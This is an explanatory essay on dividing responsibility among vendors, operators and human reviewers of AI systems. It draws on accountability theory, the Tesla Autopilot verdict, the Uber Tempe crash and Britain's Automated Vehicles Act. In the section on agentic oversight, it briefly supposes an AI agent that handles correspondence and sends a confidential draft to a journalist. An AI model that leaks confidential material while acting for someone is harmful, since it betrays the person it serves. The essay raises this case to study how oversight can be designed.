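# Dividing responsibility between operators, vendors and AI in human-in-the-loop systems

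## The parties and the kinds of responsibility

In a human-in-the-loop system, software recommends a decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. When a decision harms someone, the person who approved it, the organisation that used the software and the company that supplied it can each blame the others. Settling who is responsible requires finding out who made the decision, who could have prevented the harm and who holds the records of what happened. Somebody must then answer for the harm, and there must be a way to make them do so.

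In a hypothetical case, a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company and uses it to assess mortgage applications. The system confuses an applicant with someone of the same name who has unpaid debts, and it recommends a refusal. A loan officer looks at the score and approves the recommendation, and the refusal goes out. The applicant loses the house and her deposit. The software company is the vendor and the bank is the operator (EU law calls them the provider and the deployer). The loan officer is the human reviewer. The AI system contributes to the outcome but cannot be a defendant, since no legal system treats AI as a person.

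### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the refusal can mean four different things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role responsibility means having a task or duty because of one's position. Causal responsibility means having been a cause of what happened. Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters most here, means deserving blame for it. Legal liability means owing compensation or facing punishment for it.

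Suppose also that the vendor's engineers knew the software mixes up people who share a name and kept quiet about it. The officer's screen shows a score but none of the data behind it. The country's law makes a lender pay for a wrongful refusal, whoever was at fault. The four meanings of responsibility then apply to four different parties. The officer had the task of checking, the AI system's output caused the refusal, the vendor deserves most or all of the blame, and the bank owes the applicant money.

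The causal finding is the least important of these. Porter and colleagues require only that something was *a* cause, and they suggest testing whether it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The wrong score, the officer's click and the vendor's matching code all pass that test, so "the AI caused it" can be true without settling who should pay. On their account, an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but it cannot bear duties, liability or blame, because it cannot choose to act differently. A company that talks about handing responsibility over to its software is either confused or avoiding its own responsibility.

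They also distinguish two kinds of moral responsibility. It is fair to ask a person for reasons if they brought something about voluntarily. It is fair to resent them or demand an apology only if they also fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. The loan officer may well owe the applicant an explanation without deserving her anger.

Legal liability has its own conditions. In common-law countries, a negligence claim succeeds if the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and if the breach caused harm of the kind the duty covers. Other rules, such as strict liability for defective products and an employer's vicarious liability for its employees' wrongs, do not require the defendant to be at fault. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) allow an exception in a companion work,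 *What's my role?*, because vicarious liability can fall on someone who did not contribute causally to the harm. Vicarious liability is one way a claim about an individual's mistake can reach an organisation.

### In the loop and on the loop

How much the loan officer can fairly answer for depends on her place in the process. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify a person's role by what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision would be issued, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision would be issued anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. The loan officer is a gate. If the bank reprogrammed the system to send refusals after an hour unless she objected, she would become a switch, though her desk and workload might look the same. An influential older scale of automation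 puts these two set-ups on neighbouring steps, as if the change were one of degree.

The difference affects blame because it determines whether the person helped cause the outcome. A gatekeeper's approval is a cause of every decision that passes, so she cannot say she played no part, and whether she is to blame depends on what she knew and what else she could have done. Someone who only watches a process that runs by itself has not caused its outputs, so she can be blamed only for an omission. The accuser then has to show that she had a duty to watch, some sign that things were going wrong, and enough time to act on it.

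A mandatory sign-off is not necessarily the better safeguard. Baum and Laux count it as in the loop "however routine", but they do not count clicking through without judgement as oversight. Oversight in their sense requires someone who is prepared, and in a position, to notice trouble and intervene. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias still gives the required approval, but her own judgement adds little or nothing.

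The vocabulary is not settled, and two classifications place the loan officer's job differently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts set-ups by how far the person's input can change the result. In trivial monitoring, which the paper groups with on-the-loop supervision, the person can only let the output through or halt it. In endpoint action, the person finishes the work by choosing among real alternatives. In involved interaction, person and machine pass the work back and forth with no fixed limit. An officer who can only pass or block a refusal is therefore in the loop for Baum and Laux but a trivial monitor for Chiodo and colleagues. Both descriptions are accurate, because her click is necessary to the refusal but contributes almost nothing to its content. This puts her in an uncomfortable position if she is blamed for it.

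AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions by themselves, fit neither arrangement well. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence at dozens of items an hour. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she looked only at weekly patterns, she would miss a confidential draft sent to a journalist. They propose that she set the agent's rules and limits in advance, specify when it must stop and ask, and revise all of these after inspecting what it did. She is then responsible mainly for how well she set the rules.

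### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the classic statement of the worry that nobody may be fairly answerable. It starts from the ordinary rule for machines, under which an operating manual specifies how a device will behave and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a user can't expect to have to manage an exploding candle.

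A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The user did not choose that behaviour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own parameters. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. The mortgage case above contains no such gap, because the vendor's engineers knew of the fault. It would come close to one if the system had learned from the bank's own records, months after installation, to confuse people with the same name, and no reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

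The argument assumes that people who could not have predicted a particular error cannot justly answer for it, which is open to doubt. Matthias concedes in a note that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such a product without properly warning of its dangers. Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that people who set AI agents to work owe those affected an explanation of the outcome even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) cites the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who distinguish having nobody to blame from having nobody who can explain what happened and from having nobody in a position to prevent it. An unpredictable machine may well leave nobody to blame, but people might still be required to explain what happened or to take precautions.

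Matthias considers and rejects having a person check every output of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert controlling it, Matthias argues, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". The invented bank does have a person check the machine's output, but the machine is still useful because she spends only four minutes on each file.

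### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame and the technological system is protected, even though that person had only limited control over it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automatic controls gave way to manual flight. The pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses, raised the nose when they should have lowered it. At the most extreme angle, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It resumed whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The French investigators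 listed training, crew response and system feedback among the causes. American headlines focused on the pilots, even though Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the part, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish attributes this pattern of blame partly to certification. The authorities treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only component that can have failed.

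Sometimes blame falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator, as it did with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see the error, and months of inquiry had already located the fault by the time the press took up the story. Elish concludes that crumple zones form most readily in the first days after a much-publicised accident, and the contrast with the Therac-25 suggests that they also need an operator who visibly could have done something. The evidence comes from a handful of accidents and their coverage, chiefly American, and concerns public perception more than law. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) offers recent support on public perception, finding that when a person and an AI share moral responsibility as team-mates, people shift it towards the person.

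Porter and colleagues call the legal counterpart of the crumple zone a "liability sink", and cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. According to Chiodo and colleagues' reconstruction, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, the software misclassified her for most of that time, and the safety driver received a warning with 0.2 seconds left. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party held criminally liable, while prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, which makes the case harder than Flight 447. But a negligent operator can still be a crumple zone if she takes the blame for other parties' faults as well as her own. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same shift of blame in a hospital, where a chatbot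 recommends medicines that the patient should not have and the blame goes to the nurse, whose job is now to catch such errors.

### Many hands

More people contributed to the mortgage refusal than the four parties suggest. Somebody supplied the vendor's data, somebody at the bank set the threshold for refusals, and a manager decided on the four minutes. Political theorists have called this the problem of many hands since Thompson's work of 1980. As Ryan and colleagues summarise it, so many people contribute to an outcome that identifying those responsible is difficult even in principle. Closer cooperation between person and machine can make the problem worse. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person real influence, but they warn that the person's inputs and the AI's outputs affect each other, so it may not be possible to tell, even from a full log, whose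 contribution led to the error.

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, bring these failures under one heading. Harm for which nobody is liable is not in itself a gap, they point out. Nobody owes damages for a lightning strike, and few people find that unjust. A falling drone is different, because people chose to launch it. A liability gap, for these Leiden scholars, is a mismatch between what the law imposes and what the parties are morally responsible for, and it takes four forms:

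- The law holds nobody liable, typically because the technology has taken over the decision.
- It holds the wrong party liable, which is where the moral crumple zone belongs.
- It holds several parties liable, and each escapes by blaming the others, or they end up with disproportionate shares.
- Several legal regimes compete, and each party shelters under the one that suits it.

Custers and colleagues propose letting responsibilities overlap as a remedy. The law might presume everyone in the chain liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. It might also recognise partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem but not to solve it. The loan officer could have a partial duty of this kind. Custers and colleagues admit that the approach may discourage innovation and would not close every gap. Courts would also have to decide each party's share of responsibility.

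### When blame is fair

A fairly old view of what blame requires underlies both failures. The person must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out, had control over what she did, and had an alternative she could have taken in practice. Porter and colleagues add that the task itself should be clear, achievable with the time and support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The loan officer's situation falls short on nearly all of these conditions. She cannot see the data, she has four minutes, and if overriding the system counts against her productivity target, the bank has set her two conflicting tasks. If she had the applicant's file, an hour and the freedom to override, she would deserve a good deal of blame for the same click.

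These conditions apply to one person at a time. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extend them to a whole arrangement of people and machines. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it expressed a demand that humans remain in control of lethal decisions. The two philosophers argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person may press a button without the information or options needed to do anything useful with it. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

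The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. An image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well failed this condition because it was detecting snow in the background. A credit system fails in the same way if it responds to a surname when the bank's reason for refusing is unpaid debt.

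Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The requirement that the same person understand both is the most useful part of the account for dividing responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Every post is filled, but there is a gap because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. The same gap arises in the mortgage case if the vendor's engineers assume that the bank will catch mismatched names, while the officer, who knows that she answers for refusals, believes the matching is sound.

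A system that meets both conditions is not necessarily good, since people can fully control a system and use it for bad ends. The conditions also don't determine what percentage of the responsibility each party bears. They do identify what someone would have to change. The vendor could disclose the fault, or the bank could show the officer the underlying data and give her time to read it. Judging whether she had a fair chance to notice the error also requires evidence, and a log that contains only her click will count against her. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logs that record both the decision and what the person could see when approving it. In the mortgage case, the bank or the vendor would hold such a log, and both have an interest in what it contains.

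## The Tesla Autopilot trial: a jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction, where the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into a couple who had pulled over to look at the stars. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Insurance Journal, it was the first federal jury to give a verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

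This case has fewer parties than the mortgage case. Tesla was the vendor, and there was no organisation between it and the person using its system. McGee both decided when to use Autopilot and had to supervise it. He was on the loop, since the car steered without requiring his approval and he could take over at any moment.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims and experts the jury would hear. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on this type of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, but the automatic steering stayed on. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard alert warned him that the cruise control would not brake while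 he pressed the accelerator. The car's software then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, for no recorded reason. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later accepted that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which takes about eleven seconds to cover at 62 mph.

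### What Tesla promised and what the driver believed

Autopilot combined cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes this combination as Level 2, which means the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the driving. Tesla told owners much the same in the manual, and warned them to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads and never to depend on emergency braking to avoid a collision. But Tesla did not prevent anyone from switching Autopilot on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road where people often walk and park.

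Tesla's publicity gave a different impression. In one commercial the company said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash Elon Musk, the chief executive, compared human drivers to lift operators and predicted that, by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make the car less safe. Nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk, and he did not think Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes that the court called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context.

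McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at stop signs was his job, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would brake for a parked car. Much of the case depended on these beliefs. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn anyone about the danger of driving without looking, because every driver knows it. Judge Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious.

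### The arguments at trial

In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) restated its defence that McGee was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and had ignored or overridden every safety feature in the car. Tesla argued that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It added that it had designed its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road. The company also said that if juries punish manufacturers because a safety feature emboldens a few reckless drivers, manufacturers will stop adding such features.

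Angulo and Benavides's family could win their case against Tesla even if McGee was also at fault. They argued that Tesla had encouraged his kind of carelessness and then failed to guard against it. They said Tesla could have monitored drivers better and used the car's location to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a technique called geofencing that Cadillac already used for a rival system. They also argued that since the software had detected the Tahoe, it could have sounded an alarm or braked.

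The evidence on monitoring looks the most damaging to Tesla. The car judged a driver's attention by the slight force of hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many less than ten minutes apart. He frequently cleared them by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. On his last trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot. Alan Moore, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, believed a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

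The plaintiffs' evidence on causation was weaker. Moore conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot, and that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who also testified for the plaintiffs, had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany on that question, 47 of the 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

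These concessions did not end the case, because under Florida law a harm can have several legal causes. The plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, even if it was not the main one. Judge Bloom dismissed their claim of negligent misrepresentation because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The marketing still mattered to the design claim, because one of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Tesla's statements are evidence of what consumers expected.

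### How the plaintiffs obtained the crash data

Tesla controlled much of the evidence about what the car had detected. The most important item was an "augmented" video, which overlays the camera's view with the objects the software identified. Without it, the plaintiffs could easily have proved that McGee was not looking, but would have struggled to prove that the car had identified the Tahoe and failed to react. Moore used the video to argue that an alarm at the moment of detection would have given McGee time to avoid the crash or at least slow down.

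Accounts differ on how the plaintiffs obtained this material. In a Bloomberg interview that Tesla attached to its motion, Cummings said that the data had been deleted and that the plaintiffs' digital forensics specialist recovered it. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was neither deleted nor corrupted. Condon (2025), in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, reports that Tesla said its failure to offer the evidence earlier was a mistake and was not deliberate.

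Tesla's motion also cites an earlier ruling in which Judge Bloom found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. She seems to have changed her mind about the bad faith. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over crash data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Plaintiffs who could not afford a forensics specialist would probably have gone to trial without the video, and the jury might well have given McGee a larger share of the blame.

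### From 33% to $243 million

The jury valued the harm at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's parents. These are compensatory damages, which repay the victims for what they suffered. Florida apportions them by fault, so Tesla owes 33% of the total:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

The other $86.43 million is McGee's share. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial, but the jury still assigned him a percentage of the fault. If he paid less than his share, the plaintiffs cannot recover the difference from Tesla, as they could have under joint and several liability.

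Jurors do not have to explain a figure like 33%, and giving reasons for it is easier than calculating it. McGee had the last opportunity to prevent the crash. He knew his task, had the controls in his hands and needed only to look up, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. Tesla's opportunity came earlier and lasted for months, during which the car recorded repeated strikeouts. There is no common unit for comparing McGee's eleven seconds of inattention with Tesla's three months of inaction, and another jury could reasonably have chosen 20% or 50%.

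The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. These punish a defendant for its own conduct and deter others from repeating it, so Tesla's 33% share of the fault does not reduce them. They are also harder to obtain, because the plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In cases about car design, Florida's courts require a disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter".

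Judge Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because of an earlier warning. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, recommended that carmakers confine automated control to the conditions they had designed it for. Tesla did not reply to the report, and it did not geofence Autopilot, although there was evidence that it could have. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' lawyer encouraged the jury to award a large sum by telling them that $236 million was a rounding error for a company worth about $77 billion.

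Tesla therefore owes $242.57 million, nearly twice the value the jury put on the entire harm, although it bears a third of the fault. More than four-fifths of that sum is punitive. Whether all of it survives may depend on the word "awarded". Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". If that means the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the punitive award stands. Tesla argues that it means only the $42.57 million it must pay, and that the US Constitution in any case allows no more than a one-to-one ratio. If the appeal court leaves the finding of liability and the compensatory sum alone, these are the main possible results:

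| Punitive damages | Compensatory sum | Punitive sum | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded them | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Limited to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| None | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |

According to Condon, the plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million and Tesla refused. If the court removes all the punitive damages, Tesla will have saved money by refusing, at least before legal costs. In all the other outcomes in the table, it would have saved money by settling. A vendor that expects to pay only for its percentage of the harm has much less reason to settle, or to fix the product, than one that also faces punitive damages.

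### The appeal, the bill and the settlements

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal reported that she held that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek reports that they asked the court to give judgment for Tesla or order a new trial, or failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory sum. They argued that excessive punitive awards deter useful innovation. Two business-friendly groups also filed briefs that day. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible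 and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

The appeal appears to be undecided. The Chamber's page on the case lists it as pending, and the latest entry there is the Chamber's brief of 9 July. Press coverage of a Tesla settlement in September still described the February refusal as the latest step.

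The punitive award is the part of the verdict most at risk, and the cap is only one reason. In February 2025 a Florida state appeals court barred a punitive claim against Tesla over another 2019 crash, which killed the driver, Jeremy Banner. Kuntz (2025), in *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025*, wrote for that court that Banner's estate had not shown the level of negligence that punitive damages require. Judge Bloom declined to follow the decision four months later. She reasoned that the Banner case was at an earlier stage and that the appeals court had no evidence before it that Tesla knew of the danger or that other manufacturers had avoided it. Both courts applied the same standard to the same product, and their rulings differed largely because the plaintiffs before Judge Bloom had gathered more evidence.

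Florida senator Tom Leek tried to change the standard. His Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, but Electrek notes that Leek can file it again next session. A lobbying firm in the state capital had recently begun to represent Tesla on this kind of liability.

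Tesla has avoided jury trials in other cases by settling them. By February 2026 it had settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports another settlement in June 2026, over a pedestrian's death involving Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving feature.

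In September Tesla settled, on confidential terms, a case over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine at 70 mph in California in 2023. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed claims based on Musk's statements to proceed. Such a settlement pays the family sooner and spares them an appeal, but it doesn't divide the fault or give others guidance on what a vendor owes.

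### The Uber test car in Tempe

Fault was divided very differently after an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reports that the first headlines blamed Uber, but attention shifted to the driver's distraction within a few days.

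Uber had more control over its car than Tesla had over McGee's. It developed the driving system, ran the tests and set the terms of the safety driver's work, so it was both vendor and operator. McGee owned his car and had chosen to speed in it. If responsibility followed control, Uber's share should have been larger than Tesla's. But the safety driver's case went through the criminal courts, which decide whether each accused person is guilty and cannot divide fault into shares. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, so only the driver could be convicted.

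US investigators looked beyond the driver in both cases. In November 2019, months after prosecutors had cleared Uber, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency.

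Judge Bloom cited official findings about Autopilot from investigations of other crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive while encouraging them to trust it, and that its name suggested drivers were not in control. Tesla responded with a voluntary recall in December 2023, but it still did not geofence the system, and the regulator later counted 20 further crashes. The two agencies identified a similar weakness at both companies, and in Miami a civil jury could make Tesla liable for a share of the damages because of it.

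### How well jury apportionment works

Apportionment is valuable because it lets a jury hold the vendor responsible without excusing the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as a warning to Tesla that blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries, but adds that the award might not survive an appeal. In the Bloomberg interview, Cummings said more bluntly that drivers had until then been the company's "scapegoat".

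It is very slow, however. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and it may be eight years after the crash before Tesla knows what it owes. Regulators changed the product sooner. A California judge decided in December 2025 that "Autopilot" was a misleading name for Tesla to use in its advertising, and two months later the company agreed to drop it to avoid a 30-day suspension of its sales there. Electrek reports that the company has since stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada.

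The cost of such a trial also limits who can use it. The plaintiffs needed expert witnesses, a forensics specialist and lawyers willing to fight a very large company for years, which makes sense when the harm may be worth $129 million. The mortgage applicant who lost a house and a deposit could not afford that. Benavides and Angulo were also bystanders. In a case like Mendoza's, where the driver died, a jury can count the driver's own carelessness against the family's claim.

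Even a vendor that wants to comply learns little from the verdict. It does not show which of the plaintiffs' theories the jury accepted, as Tesla complained in its motion. The jurors may have objected to the lack of geofencing, the weak monitoring, the silent alarm or the warnings in the manual, and each would require a different fix.

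## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: the company answers for the driving

The Miami jury divided the fault between Tesla and its driver more than six years after the crash. Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles much of the question in advance. Under the Act, the government decides whether a car drives itself or only assists its driver. The person at the wheel remains responsible for the driving if the car only assists. If the car drives itself, a company answers for the driving, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for it. Most of the Act is not yet in force, so no court has tested this arrangement.

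The Act grew out of a four-year review, which ended with the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The Commissions, public bodies that recommend legal reforms, wanted a sharp legal line between driver assistance and self-driving, although they accepted that the technology improves by degrees and that a very good assistance system can look much like a self-driving one. They wanted this line because people find it harder to watch a task than to do it. Once a driver's attention has wandered, she can do little about an imminent collision. The Commissions argued that if the law lets her look away, it cannot then hold her accountable for failing to notice something.

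### Where the line falls

A car passes the self-driving test if its makers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that is safe only while someone watches it therefore fails, even if that person rarely has to step in. A driver on the loop, as McGee was, is a sign that the car counts as driver assistance rather than self-driving.

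The transport secretary applies the test to a particular feature in particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in towns. The authorisation must specify where the feature may operate, how it switches on and off, and whether it needs a person in the driving seat.

The Law Commissions first proposed a looser test for cars with nobody at the wheel, which could have counted as self-driving even if a remote worker was monitoring them on a screen. A significant minority of those consulted objected that a car would be disqualified if someone inside it did the same monitoring. The Commissions changed their minds and recommended the same test for cars with and without someone at the wheel.

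People also disagree about how safe the car must be. The Act requires at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) reports that some respondents found even this too low for machines that never tire. Industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one, and the department has proposed keeping the minimum. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) questions whether safety results from American cities will carry over to London's complex roads.

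### Who answers for what

Every self-driving car must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company that puts the car forward for authorisation. This is usually the vendor, whether it made the car, wrote the software or did both in a joint venture. The entity must be reputable, solvent and competent, and must ensure the car keeps passing the test for as long as the authorisation lasts. A public register records its name. However many suppliers contributed to the software, one entity answers to the regulator for how the car drives, which is a practical remedy for the problem of many hands.

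The user-in-charge is the person who sits in the driving seat, able to take control, while the car drives itself. She is not responsible for the driving, but she is legally the driver for every other purpose. She must have a licence, be sober and stay awake. She is also responsible for things like the car's roadworthiness, its load and children's seat belts. The car's registered keeper must arrange insurance. The Act also makes it an offence to use a self-driving car when a competent and careful user would have seen that its condition made it dangerous.

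Some cars, such as driverless taxis, will need no user-in-charge. Everyone inside is a passenger, and a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator has to detect and deal with problems such as a breakdown or a passenger in difficulty. The self-driving entity still answers for the driving. One company may hold both roles.

### How the immunity starts and ends

Under section 46, a person becomes a user-in-charge when the car has an authorised feature of the right kind, the feature is engaged, and she is in the car and in a position to control it but not controlling it. Section 47 then protects her from liability for any offence arising from the way the car is driven, including speeding, running a red light and dangerous driving.

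Section 47 also gives her some protection after she takes the wheel. Suppose the car hands over control when it is already far too close to a lorry. She commits no offence if a collision results from what the car did earlier and she drove as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver.

Under section 48, the user-in-charge loses her immunity for an offence arising from where the car is parked, if she chose to leave it there, and for driving into a toll area without paying. She also loses it if she deliberately tampered with the equipment to make the car drive itself somewhere its authorisation does not cover, or knew that someone else had. She keeps it if the government has withdrawn the authorisation and she could not reasonably have known.

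The most important exception concerns the transition demand, the car's signal that the user must take control by the end of a set period. Ministers must make rules to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that any lawful user, including a disabled user, can perceive the signal and has enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period, alert the user again when it ends, and deal safely with the situation if she has still not responded.

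The Act does not set the length of the period. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) notes that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds and this has become the usual international benchmark.

Suppose that Britain adopts 10 seconds. A woman is reading email on her car's built-in screen while the car drives itself along a motorway at 70 mph. It detects roadworks that it cannot handle and issues a transition demand, and the screen goes blank. She has about 313 metres of road in which to look up, understand the situation and take over. Her position under the criminal law depends on when the crash happens and what she has done by then:

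| Time of crash | What she has done | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds before the demand | Read her email | Immune |
| 6 seconds after it | Looked up, but not taken control | Immune |
| 9 seconds after it | Taken control at 7 seconds | Liable as a driver, unless the car's earlier driving led to the crash and hers was careful and competent |
| 13 seconds after it | Never taken control | No longer immune, unless the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response |
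| 60 seconds after it | Driven since 7 seconds, then made a mistake of her own | Liable as a driver |

The crash at 13 seconds is the hardest case, because responsibility has passed to someone who may not have touched the wheel. A court would judge her as it would judge a driver who had behaved the same way, without treating her as having steered the car. A driver who sits at the wheel of a moving car and does nothing faces serious legal consequences.

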